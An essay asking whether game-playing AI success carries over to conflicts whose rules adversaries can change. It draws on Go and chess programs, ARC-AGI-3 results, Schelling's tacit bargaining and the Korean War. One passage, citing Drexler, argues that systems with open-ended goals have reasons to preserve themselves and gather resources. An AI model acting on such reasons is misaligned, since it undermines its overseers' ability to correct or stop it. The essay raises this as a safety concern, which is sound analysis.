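# Fixed rules and contestable rules: what separates winning games from handling open-world conflict

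## What a game fixes and a conflict leaves open

AI systems now play chess, Go and some computer games better than the best human players. The rules of these games are fixed before play begins, and neither side can change them during play. People have long described wars, diplomatic crises and computer intrusion campaigns in the language of games, with players, moves and stakes. But the parties to these conflicts can bring in new participants, raise the stakes, abandon a restraint both had kept, or do something the other side had not thought of.

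Whether skill at games carries over to open-world conflict is a practical question for armed forces, which use wargames (simulated conflicts, on a map, around a table or on a computer) to prepare operations and decide what to buy. The British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory commissioned a study of this question, and *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020) compares games with wargames feature by feature. A further question is whether open-world conflict calls for an AI system that pursues lasting goals of its own or a set of systems that each do a limited job for the people in charge.

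### A game of Go and the crisis over Cuba

In Go two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. The action space of a game is the set of moves open to a player at a given point. In Go, as Goodman and colleagues count it, the action space holds at most 361 placements, one for each point on the board, less the points that stones already occupy. (The usual rules also let a player pass.)

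In October 1962 American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy's advisers argued over air strikes, an invasion and a naval blockade. Kennedy chose the blockade and called it a "quarantine", because international law treats a blockade as an act of war. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, first offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. A day later he also asked the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade and privately assured Khrushchev that the missiles in Turkey would be removed. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

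| | Go | The crisis of 1962 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Players | Two, Black and White | Two governments at the centre, with Cuba, Turkey, the NATO allies and the United Nations all involved at some point |
| Legal moves | A stone on an empty point, with a few forbidden placements, or a pass | No list |
| Information | Both players see the whole board | Each side saw a part; American planners did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had nuclear warheads for their short-range weapons |
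| Scoring | A count, by a method that the players accept beforehand | Each government had its own idea of success and revised it on the way |
| Ending | Two passes in a row, or a resignation | A Soviet announcement on 28 October, then a quarrel over Soviet bombers that kept the quarantine in force until 20 November |
| Referee | An official whose ruling binds both players | None; both governments held a veto in the UN Security Council |

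The renaming of the blockade has no counterpart in Go, where an illegal placement is illegal whatever the player calls it. Kennedy's choice of word mattered because whether the act amounted to war depended partly on how both governments chose to treat it. Go also has no counterpart to Khrushchev's second letter, which added to the issues in dispute partway through the crisis.

A set of options can be very large and still be closed. Goodman and colleagues estimate that Go has about $10^{170}$ possible positions and that StarCraft II, a computer game of armies and economies, has at least $10^8$ possible actions at a single moment. These sets are closed because the game's software already contains a response to every action in them. Kennedy's advisers had perhaps half a dozen serious options, but any adviser could have added another.

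Military wargames lie somewhere in between. Goodman and colleagues note that their winning conditions can differ between sides and could change during a campaign, and that a neutral party may ally itself with either side depending on events. In a wargame with human umpires, the commander often has to rely on reports from units and never sees everything they see. Designers often reduce the outcome to a numerical score, so someone has to decide how many casualties a captured bridge is worth, whereas the rules of Go already settle how the game is scored. A badly weighted score can produce implausible play by the AI.

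### Rules that create an activity and rules that restrain one

The philosopher John Searle's distinction between regulative and constitutive rules helps explain why breaking a rule can stop a game, while a crisis continues regardless. In *Constitutive Rules*, Searle (2018) describes regulative rules as governing an activity that exists anyway. People would still drive, for example, without the American rule of keeping to the right. Constitutive rules create the activity and have the form "x counts as y in context c". A person who ignores enough of the rules of chess is not playing chess. Limits on war are mostly regulative. If a government bombs a city it had previously spared, it breaks a limit, but the war goes on, probably worse than before. Conflict also has some constitutive rules. A declaration of war is one of Searle's examples of an institutional fact, which exists only because people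 accept it. The range of a missile is what he calls a brute fact, which governments cannot renegotiate.

The Dutch historian Johan Huizinga wrote in *Homo Ludens* (1949) that the rules of a game bind absolutely. The game survives a cheat, who pretends to follow the rules, but a spoil-sport wrecks it for everyone by openly refusing to follow them, so the other players throw him out. A state that secretly exceeds an arms limit is a cheat in this sense, and it gains most while the other side believes that the limit holds. If the state openly renounces the limit, it becomes a spoil-sport, though one that other states cannot throw out. Huizinga also noted that spoil-sports, such as outlaws and revolutionaries, sometimes found a new community with its own rules, which is closer to what a government does when it breaks one limit and proposes another.

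In *Finite and Infinite Games* (1986), the religion scholar James Carse called a game finite when people play it to win and infinite when they play it to keep the play going. The rules of a finite game cannot change during play, but the rules of an infinite game must change whenever the players agree that somebody's victory threatens to end it. Although the rules of war shift, Carse treated the Second World War as a finite conflict with agreed boundaries. He wrote that the opponents agreed not to bomb Heidelberg and Paris and left Switzerland out. (He does not explain how enemies came to agree on this, and if each was holding back for its own reasons, the boundary was weaker.) Neither category quite fits a crisis like that of 1962, because a belligerent may change the rules alone in order to win, whereas players of an infinite game change them together to keep everyone in.

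### Unknown, changed and contestable rules

Someone who remarks that real conflict lacks fixed rules could mean any of three things, and they make very different demands on a player.

Unknown rules are fixed, but the player has to discover them. In the card game Mao, for example, the other players by custom refuse to explain the rules to newcomers and give them a penalty card for each breach. Because the rules stay the same, a patient newcomer can learn them from the penalties.

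Changed rules are rules that someone outside the contest alters, such as a designer who issues a new version of a computer game or a federation that revises its scoring. Old experience can mislead the player, who therefore has to notice the change and drop some habits. But the designer is not trying to beat this player, and the rules are fixed again once the new version is out.

Contestable rules are limits on a conflict that last only while the parties keep them, and that a party can break, reinterpret or replace. The quarantine line around Cuba was one. The opponent can change such a rule when the change will hurt most, and can choose the very limit the other side has come to rely on. The parties may disagree about whether anyone has broken a rule. Since either side can change the rules, doing so is part of the action space.

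This is why success with one kind is weak evidence of success with the next. A system that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it has learned rules that stay fixed, so its success doesn't show how it would cope if a designer revised them. A system that adapts quickly to revisions has still not faced an opponent who changes the rules on purpose. Real cases can also mix the kinds. Some limits in war are tacit, meaning that adversaries observe them without a formal agreement, and a government may have to work out what such a limit is while also judging whether it will last.

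### Goals, tasks and services

A goal can be persistent, open-ended, or both. A persistent goal is one that a system keeps and acts on across tasks without anyone assigning it again. An open-ended goal, such as "make the country safer," has no stated point of completion and no fixed list of means. A thermostat's goal is persistent in a trivial sense, since it holds a room at 20 degrees day after day, but it isn't open-ended, because the thermostat can only switch a heater on and off. An outside adviser might work on making the country safer for one afternoon and then forget about it, so the adviser's goal is open-ended but not persistent. A foreign ministry keeps the same goal for generations, which makes it both.

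A long task need not involve either. Translating a century of diplomatic correspondence might occupy a system for months, but the task would still be bounded, with a stated objective, limited resources and an end. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that systems performing bounded tasks need not have open-ended goals, however intelligent they are, even when people apply them to long-term problems. This matters for safety because a system whose goal has indefinite scope has a reason to preserve itself and gather resources. Doing so helps with almost any such goal but would only get in the way of a translation job.

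An AI service is an AI system that performs bounded tasks on request, as opposed to an agent with goals of its own. Translation is one of Drexler's main examples. However much a translation system has absorbed about history or psychology, it applies that knowledge only to translating text. Services can be combined, and one of them can build new services, so Drexler expected a large enough collection to deliver what people want from a general-purpose agent. His model allows systems that act in the world, provided that they are stable and built around a task. The difference between a service and an agent with its own goals is therefore whether the system has an objective that outlasts the assignment, not whether it acts or only advises.

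People choose the assignments, and Drexler thought that competition would give them little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. He also observed that human organisations that use AI services may pursue power and resources quite hard. A ministry with persistent, open-ended goals could in principle run entirely on AI services that have no such goals.

### The argument in four premises

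The case for thinking that serious conflict demands an AI system with lasting goals of its own can now go into numbered steps.

1. The games at which AI systems beat the best human players have fixed rules: no player can alter the moves, the scoring or the ending during play.
2. Serious conflict does not have fixed rules. Its limits are contestable.
3. A party that is to act well under contestable rules has to keep redefining the problem, including who is taking part, what moves are possible and what would count as success.
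4. Only a system with persistent, open-ended goals can keep redefining the problem in this way.

If all four hold, an AI system that handles serious conflict must have persistent, open-ended goals.

The evidence on premise 1 is the record of game-playing systems, especially how they perform when someone withholds or changes the rules. The evidence on premise 2 is mostly the history of how adversaries have set and kept limits in war, and how conflicts have widened despite those limits. The evidence on premise 3 consists of moves that the opponent's model did not include, and of how language models behave in simulated crises and in wargames where players may propose any move.

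Premise 4 makes the strongest claim, because of the word "only". A party to a long conflict might need to keep only records, plans and commitments from one month to the next, without the AI system holding any goal of its own. The premise also requires the system that does the planning to notice when the problem has changed. In an actual ministry, an official could do that, or a second service with the bounded task of checking whether the first is still working on the right question.

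## What fixed rules give a game-playing system, and what happens when they change

The strongest game-playing programs learn mostly by self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself and its developers train it on the results. Self-play can work without human games, but it requires a way to determine, for any position, which moves are legal, what position each move leads to, and who has won when the game is over. If the rules are fixed, a short program can compute all of this as often as the training requires.

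### How self-play uses the rules

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues presented in 2017, learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go in this way. At its centre is a neural network that takes in a position and puts out a probability $p$ for each move and a number $v$, between −1 and 1, that estimates the final result. The network's weights start out random, so the first games are nonsense. Training then repeats these steps:

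1. From the current position, the program simulates 800 continuations. The search favours moves that the network rates highly or that did well in earlier simulations, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. The rules generate every position along the way.
2. The program plays a move, usually one that the search visited often.
3. When the game ends, the rules give a score $z$: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program attaches this score as a label to every position in the game, from the point of view of the player whose turn it was.
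4. The training adjusts the weights to reduce $(z-v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p$, where $\pi$ is the proportion of the search that went to each move. This pulls $v$ towards the actual result and $p$ towards the moves that the search preferred. (A further small term discourages large weights.)
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

In its published chess training run, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. It won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program.

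The label in step 3 comes from the rules, so nobody has to judge whether each move was wise. A single label can mislead, since a player can lose from a good position, but such errors average out over millions of games. The Cuban Missile Crisis can't be replayed to average out errors in this way, and historians still disagree about who came out ahead.

The most impressive results that Goodman and colleagues reviewed in 2020 all came from systems that had learned from many simulated games. They consider a game's difficulty for AI to depend in large part on whether the program has a fast simulator it can copy. Copying matters because a search has to return to the same position and try a different action. Even with such a simulator, they estimate that a single AlphaZero training run cost more than $250,000 and that the StarCraft II results cost several million dollars, including the development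 team. The conditions for success have not changed much since. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, write that self-play remains effective where a system has rewards, legal actions and repeated access to the environment.

Armed forces can build simulators of war that meet these conditions, but a system that trains in one learns to win the simulation.

DeepMind's later program MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2020, planned without the rules, using three functions it had learned. The first turns what is on the board or screen into an internal state. The second takes an internal state and a move, and predicts the next internal state and any immediate reward. The third predicts good moves and the final result from an internal state, much as AlphaZero's network does from a position. During training, MuZero used the second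 function to predict five moves ahead, and adjusted all three functions wherever their predictions differed from the search's choices or from what had happened in the game. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari video games.

The claim that MuZero mastered chess without knowing the rules is true of its planning, but software enforced the rules in the games it learned from. The software listed the legal moves in each actual position, moved the pieces and reported the result. MuZero didn't know the rules at first, but they stayed the same over the huge number of games in which it learned them. If someone had changed the bishop's move after training, the learned model would have kept making predictions based on the old rules until training on enough new games corrected it.

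### What the minimax guarantee covers

Beating copies of yourself might seem poor preparation for playing strangers. For two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928 explains why it can work. Write the game as a table $A$. The row player picks a row, the column player picks a column, and the entry is what the column player then pays the row player. Both may randomise. If $x$ lists the probabilities of the row player's moves and $y$ those of the column player's, the average payment is $x^\top A y$. The value of the game is

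$$v = \max_x \min_y x^\top A y.$$

The minimum over $y$ is the worst average result for a row player who uses the mix $x$. The maximum over $x$ selects the mix with the best worst case. Von Neumann showed that reversing the order gives the same value, $\min_y \max_x x^\top A y = v$. The row player can announce the best mix in advance and still average at least $v$ against any opponent, without needing a theory of how that opponent plays.

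The theorem also applies to chess and Go, although their tables would be too large to write out because they would need a row for every complete plan of play. Self-play searches for the best $x$ by trial and error. Whenever a copy of the current program exploits one of its weaknesses, training pushes the program to remove that weakness.

The guarantee holds against any $y$, and a $y$ can only spread probability over the columns of $A$. Rock-paper-scissors shows what this means. Count a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, and suppose that the row player picks each move a third of the time. Now give the column player a fourth move that beats all three of the others by 1:

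| Row player's move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Against the fourth move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average for the uniform mix | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the original game, the uniform mix guarantees the row player an average of 0 whatever the column player does. Once the column player has the fourth move, it guarantees only −1. (If the column player uses the new move a fraction $q$ of the time, the average is $-q$.) No other mix of the three old moves guarantees more, because the last column is −1 in every row. But if the row player can also use the fourth move, and it ties with itself, the value returns to 0 and both players use it every time. A row player who has the fourth move but never thinks of it still loses 1 a round, as if it were unavailable. Game theorists call this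 unawareness.

An added move needn't be that powerful to spoil the old strategy. In a German version of the game, players can also choose a well, which beats rock and scissors (they fall in) and loses to paper (it covers the well). Against an opponent who always plays the well, the old equal mix of rock, paper and scissors averages −1/3. A player can secure an average of 0 again by dropping rock and mixing paper, scissors and the well equally. A player who kept the old strategy would still play rock a third of the time, even though the well gets the same result or a better one against every move.

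The theorem also applies only to zero-sum games. A nuclear crisis is not zero-sum, because both governments can lose at once. Each can still work out the best result it can guarantee itself, but that result may be very bad, and playing for it may mean giving up a settlement both would prefer.

Some military researchers hope that game-playing AI could find the missing columns. Black and Darken (2024), of the US Naval Postgraduate School, suggest that agents with their own goals, free of habits that planners have formed over decades, could come up with things that planners would not. An agent that learns in a simulator can combine the permitted moves in ways nobody had considered, but it can't choose a move that the simulator doesn't contain, so somebody has to think of the move first and write it in.

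### Weaknesses inside fixed rules

The guarantee holds for the best mix of strategies, and a program can beat every human champion without having found that mix. The best-studied case is KataGo, an open-source Go program developed by David Wu. Wang, Gleave and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The adversary could consult the frozen network while planning its moves, so it learned where KataGo would go wrong. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

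An early version of the adversary exploited the scoring rules. It secured one corner, scattered a few hopeless stones through KataGo's territory, and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game. Human players would have agreed to remove the hopeless stones, but the computer rules left them on the board, so the territory around them didn't count for KataGo and the adversary won. Some Go players objected that this was a dispute about scoring rather than a defeat. That objection is fair, but KataGo's developer had included those rules in its training.

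A later adversary won without the trick. It lured KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings well above human level. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

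Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was KataGo's own fix, which trained it on the dangerous kind of position. A newly trained attacker beat that version in 91% of games. The second was nine rounds of alternately training attackers and training a defender against them, and a new attacker still won 81% of games. The third was a Go program built with a different type of neural network, in case the old type was at fault, and an attacker won 78% of games against it. Most of the reliable attacks were again variations on the ring.

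Premise 1 needs a small correction. These systems beat the best human players, but some of them lose to specialists that play within the same fixed rules. Self-play mostly visits positions that two copies of the program are likely to reach, and big rings are rare among them. An opponent who wants to win steers towards the rare positions. Developing the attack required a frozen copy of the opponent and a very large number of practice games, which few belligerents have, but Pelrine needed neither once he had read how the attack worked.

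Similar failures occur outside Go. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, ran an automated search for weaknesses in TiZero, a strong program for a simulated football game. The search divided the pitch into 160 cells by ball position, varied the situation in each cell, and kept the versions in which TiZero did worst compared with a set of reference players. It found faults such as mishandling offside. As with KataGo, all these failures happened under the rules the program had trained on.

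### When someone outside the contest changes the rules

Tomašev, Paquet, Hassabis and Kramnik (2020) used AlphaZero to study nine variants of chess, each with a single alteration, such as removing castling or letting players capture their own pieces. They handled each change by training a new AlphaZero from scratch. Retraining is practical if a new rule stays in force for years and a simulator of the new game is available on the first day.

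KataGo can switch between several versions of Go without retraining because Wu varied the board size and scoring rules during training and gave the network the current version as an input. This works for the versions he included, but a network trained on only one version would lack that preparation. Luo and colleagues cite 2018 experiments on Atari games with several built-in modes, in which a program that had mastered one mode could fail in another. A new mode can change the rewards, the opponents or the effects of a move, whereas a new map usually changes only the layout.

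In 2019 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up a programme to study this difficulty, called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). Research teams built agents for settings that included Monopoly, a copy of the video game Angry Birds, and balancing a pole on a cart. An agent would play a series of ordinary games. Then, without warning, the evaluators changed something, such as the dice or the strength of gravity, and left the change in place. They measured whether the agent detected the change, how often it raised false alarms, and how well it played afterwards.

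One approach from this work kept an explicit model of the game and compared its predictions with what happened. *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the pole and cart. When the pole moved differently from the prediction, the agent treated this as a sign of novelty. It then searched for a small change to the model, such as a different value for gravity, that would make its predictions match its observations again. The agent recovered quickly, and a person could see from the model what change it had inferred. It could do this only for changes its model could express, which would have excluded a second cart driver trying to knock the pole over.

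An older case comes closer to a contest over the rules. In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a national tournament for a Traveller game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat encoded the rulebook in Eurisko, a program that applied rules of thumb and invented new ones. Eurisko designed fleets overnight, fought simulated battles between them and revised the designs and its rules of thumb. In the mornings Lenat reviewed the results and discarded what looked unpromising. He won with 96 ships, most of them slow, small and heavily armoured, while most entrants brought a modest number of large ships.

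The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to put more weight on a fleet's agility. Eurisko then designed a fleet that destroyed its own damaged ships because they lowered its average agility, and Lenat won again. By his account, the organisers told him they would stop holding the tournament if he won a third time, and he withdrew.

Most of what is known about Eurisko comes from Lenat, so the details deserve some caution, although his account does not flatter the program. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. Between the two tournaments, it was Lenat who found out that the rules had changed, put the new ones into the program and decided to enter again. Eurisko adapted to the changed rules without any goal that lasted from one year to the next. This is only weak evidence against premise 4, because the organisers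 published the new rules before play began and applied them to everyone. The only move outside the game was the organisers' threat to close the tournament. Eurisko's simulator did not include moves of that kind, and Lenat dealt with the threat himself.

### ARC-AGI-3, where nobody states the rules

The systems that now do best when the rules are unknown are general-purpose language models. The main evidence comes from a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 and describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The benchmark consists of small puzzle games, called environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the goal. Each environment has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones combine what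 the earlier ones taught. The designers ran random play for up to a million steps to make sure that nobody could get past the tutorial by luck.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a score based on how few actions a system needs compared with a human. For each level, the testers take the number of actions that the second-best of ten first-time human players needed, divide it by the number the AI system needed, and square the result, up to a maximum of 1. If the human took 10 actions, a system that takes 100 scores 1%, and one that takes 12 scores 69%. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking between them doesn't lower the score.

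The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its moves and controls what it sees of earlier turns. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation's Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

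| 2026 | Model | Harness | Environments | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Best model at launch | Official | Not public | Below 1% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Not public | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own, with reasoning kept | Public | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | Not public | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Not public | 62.7% |
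| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Not public | 99.9% |

Each Astra figure is the best of several runs at different reasoning-effort settings. The Standard score falls to 38.6% at medium effort, while the Adapter score stays above 98%. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

The two middle rows for GPT-5.6 Sol come from an argument about fairness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to keeping the model's reasoning between moves and summarising old context. With these settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got beyond the first under the official harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted general-purpose settings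 that any customer can use. He still ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark.

*When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) examines why memory matters so much. In a synthetic test, a model had to use a fact from earlier in the episode. It succeeded in all 200 episodes when it could see the whole history, and again in all 200 when the harness dropped old turns but the model could look the fact up. When it couldn't look the fact up, it succeeded in 15 of 200, about what guessing would give. Lencevicius then studied what caused the 63-point gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses for another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four games. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them, while inviting the model to take notes, closed 86% of the gap. That figure is rough, because it rests on one counted run per game and set-up. Memory is still a plausible explanation, because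 a system can't use a rule it has worked out once the harness has discarded both the evidence and the conclusion.

A harness can also contain knowledge of a particular game, which transfers poorly to others. The Decoder describes tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar environment with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar environment. Models also don't yet reliably build good harnesses for themselves. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write a complete harness, play five development games through it, and revise it twice. Results across 27 such attempts ranged from zero to nearly the maximum, and a revision could damage abilities that the previous version had.

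The most successful systems seem to build for themselves the model of the rules that AlphaZero was given at the start. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness on the same idea, in which the model writes the suspected rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. They report 99% with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are self-reported, on the public environments, and the harness reran any game that scored below 80 and kept the better score. MuZero needed an enormous number of games to learn its model of the rules, while these systems need roughly as many actions as a person.

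It is less certain how well the skill extends beyond ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 came out after the benchmark's format was public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* cites results from Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, where Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. The Foundation also suspects that models were trained on puzzles similar to those in its earlier benchmarks. While solving a puzzle from one of them, Gemini 3 used the series' numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned.

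Even allowing for this, the 2026 scores are strong evidence that AI systems can discover unknown rules in small games and use them efficiently. The argument that AI can't handle open-world conflict because it needs to be told the rules is now weak.

*ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting among the abilities it tests, and a system must work out for itself what counts as winning. But each task is bounded, and the system doesn't have to carry a goal over to the next environment. It can therefore find an objective that nobody has told it without having a persistent goal of its own. The objective is also already in the game's code, whereas the governments of 1962 had no hidden answer to find.

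ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test contestable rules either. It has no opponent, and players can keep relying on a mechanic they learn on the first level because the designers built the later levels out of it. Nothing in the game changes until the player acts, which may by itself inflate the scores of slow, careful models. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues on other games, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell by 34.5 points, to 17.6, when the game kept running while the model was thinking.

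Designers could add an opponent who watches which mechanics the player depends on and changes one of them. This would be a harder and more interesting benchmark, but the software would have to list the changes the opponent may make. Each change would be one more column in a larger table $A$, and a system could train against all of them by self-play. To leave the list open, the designers would need someone to rule on moves they hadn't foreseen, as the adjudicator of an open-ended wargame does.

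## How adversaries set, keep and break the limits of a conflict

Governments at war usually leave some of their weapons unused and some enemy territory alone, even though no adjudicator rules on their moves. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz began *On War* (1832) by describing three pressures against such restraint. If one side uses all the force it can and the other holds back, the first gains an advantage, so the second has to match it. Each side also has to fear defeat until it has disarmed the other, and each tries to outdo the other's effort. Clausewitz called these pressures reciprocal action, and thought that by themselves they would drive both sides to extremes.

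Clausewitz then gave reasons why real wars stop short of the extreme. The enemies already know something about each other, so neither has to assume the worst. A country can't use all its armies, territory and allies at once, and a defeated state can hope to recover later through politics. Reciprocal action can also reduce the effort on both sides, because when one side holds back, the other has a reason to do the same. He thought civilised nations spared prisoners and towns because their intelligence had led them to more effective ways of using force, not out of kindness.

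These reasons leave open where the limits will fall, and how enemies who aren't talking to each other could settle on them.

### Limits that nobody negotiates

The American economist Thomas Schelling took up this problem in the 1950s. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) treats it as tacit bargaining, in which the parties can't or won't communicate fully and have to read each other's intentions from their actions. Schelling started with a case in which nobody disagrees. Two parachutists land in different places, each with the same map, and have to find each other without talking. Each needs to go where the other will expect them to go. On one of Schelling's maps, seven out of eight people chose the bridge.

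A focal point is an option that stands out enough for people to coordinate on it in this way. It also helps if the option is the only one of its kind. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the 11 people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

People can coordinate like this even when their interests conflict. Schelling asked respondents to play two commanders who each want as much land as possible but also want to avoid a fight. Each draws a line for their troops to occupy without seeing the other's. The troops clash if the lines overlap or leave too wide a gap. Twenty-eight respondents drew their line exactly along a river. Fifteen others produced 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings among them would have avoided a clash. A commander who got little land with the river as the boundary had no way to propose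 a different one.

Schelling called his sample unscientific, and his respondents had a lot in common. When asked where to meet in New York, most chose Grand Central Station, and he suspected this was because he had asked people in New Haven. Adversaries in a war have less in common, so limits that depend on culture are riskier for them than limits based on rivers, coastlines or the difference between none and some.

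Poison gas in the Second World War is Schelling's main example of the last kind. The armies fighting in Europe had gas but did not use it as a battlefield weapon. Both sides could follow the rule "no gas" without guessing which rule the other had in mind. With finer rules, such as gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning, they would have had to guess, and a wrong guess could have ended restraint altogether, even though some of these rules might have been fairer to both sides.

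Most of these governments had also accepted the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas in war. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts at length, Schelling argued that the treaty only supplied a rule that each side could keep on condition that the other did. He did not think the treaty explained the governments' restraint. Japan's use of gas in China, whose army could not reply in kind, supports his view.

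### What each side left alone in Korea

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. An American-led United Nations force drove the invaders back and advanced towards the Yalu River, which forms most of North Korea's border with China. China attacked in strength in November and pushed the UN force south again. The front eventually settled near the 38th parallel, which had divided the two Koreas before the war, and an armistice ended the fighting in July 1953. The fighting was as fierce as in the world wars, but it stayed within certain limits.

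| Limit | Who observed it | How the other side could recognise it | How well it held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No nuclear weapons | United States | Nobody could mistake a nuclear explosion for anything else | Until the armistice |
| No bombing of China | United States | The border ran along a river | Mostly, though some American fighter pilots chased opponents across it |
| No air attacks on bases in Japan, the port of Pusan or ships at sea | China, North Korea and the Soviet Union | Whole classes of target stayed untouched | Mostly, though light aircraft raided the Seoul area at night |
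| No Soviet forces in combat | Soviet Union | Soviet uniforms and markings did not appear | Soviet pilots broke it in secret from November 1950 |
| No crossing of the 38th parallel | Nobody for long | The line was on every map | North Korea, the UN force and China each crossed it within about six months |

Some of these limits were lopsided. *The Russians in MiG Alley*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes Soviet fighter regiments operating from Chinese airfields in Manchuria. A veteran who monitored their radio traffic recalls in American Heritage that they would dash across the Yalu to attack American aircraft, from airfields that American bombers were not allowed to attack. The United States had its own sanctuaries in Japan and Pusan, through which most of its supplies came. UN aircraft dominated the skies over the South, so the Communist side may have left these sanctuaries alone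 partly because it was unable to attack them, and not only in exchange for the safety of its Manchurian airfields.

The United States kept its limit on nuclear weapons in the Korean War while threatening to break it. Arms Control Wonk (2017) describes the threats as an attempt to make China stop fighting, and historians still disagree about how much they contributed to the armistice. Schelling thought that non-use in Korea mattered well beyond the war because it established nuclear weapons as a different kind of weapon. He wrote that if the United States had wanted to be free to use them later, it would have had a strong case for using them in Korea even without any military need.

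The most damaging failure came in the autumn of 1950, when each side tried to set a limit for the other. In early October the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, warned through the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. They crossed it within days. A few State Department officials were worried, but the prevailing view in Washington was that China would at most increase its covert help. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) counts China's entry as the second American failure of deterrence in the war, after the original invasion. Schelling explained China's entry as a tactical necessity, since China had to stop the United States from conquering all of Korea, and he saw no obvious incident that had released China from an obligation to stay out. This seems to underrate Zhou's warning, which gave Washington a conspicuous line in advance, even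 though Washington didn't believe that China would fight over it.

### When a limit enforces itself

Since no referee punishes a breach, each party has to find it worthwhile to keep the limit. Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy future agreements worth more than the immediate gain. The theory of repeated games formalizes this condition.

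Suppose that two sides observe a limit in round after round of a conflict, where a round is any occasion on which a side could change its mind. A side that breaks the limit gains $g$ at once. The other side then abandons the limit too, which leaves the first side worse off by $L$ in every later round. Let $d$, between 0 and 1, be the weight that a side gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is low for an impatient government, and for one that expects the conflict to end soon. The total cost of breaking the limit is

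$$dL + d^2L + d^3L + \dots = \frac{dL}{1-d},$$

so the limit enforces itself as long as $g \le dL/(1-d)$ for both sides.

Take $g = 6$ and $L = 2$. If $d = 0.8$, the total loss from breaking the limit is $1.6/0.2 = 8$, which exceeds the gain of 6, so the limit holds. If $d = 0.7$, the loss is only $1.4/0.3 \approx 4.67$, so the limit fails. The threshold is $d = g/(g+L) = 0.75$. The weapons and stakes are the same in both cases, so a limit can collapse just because one government starts to care less about the future.

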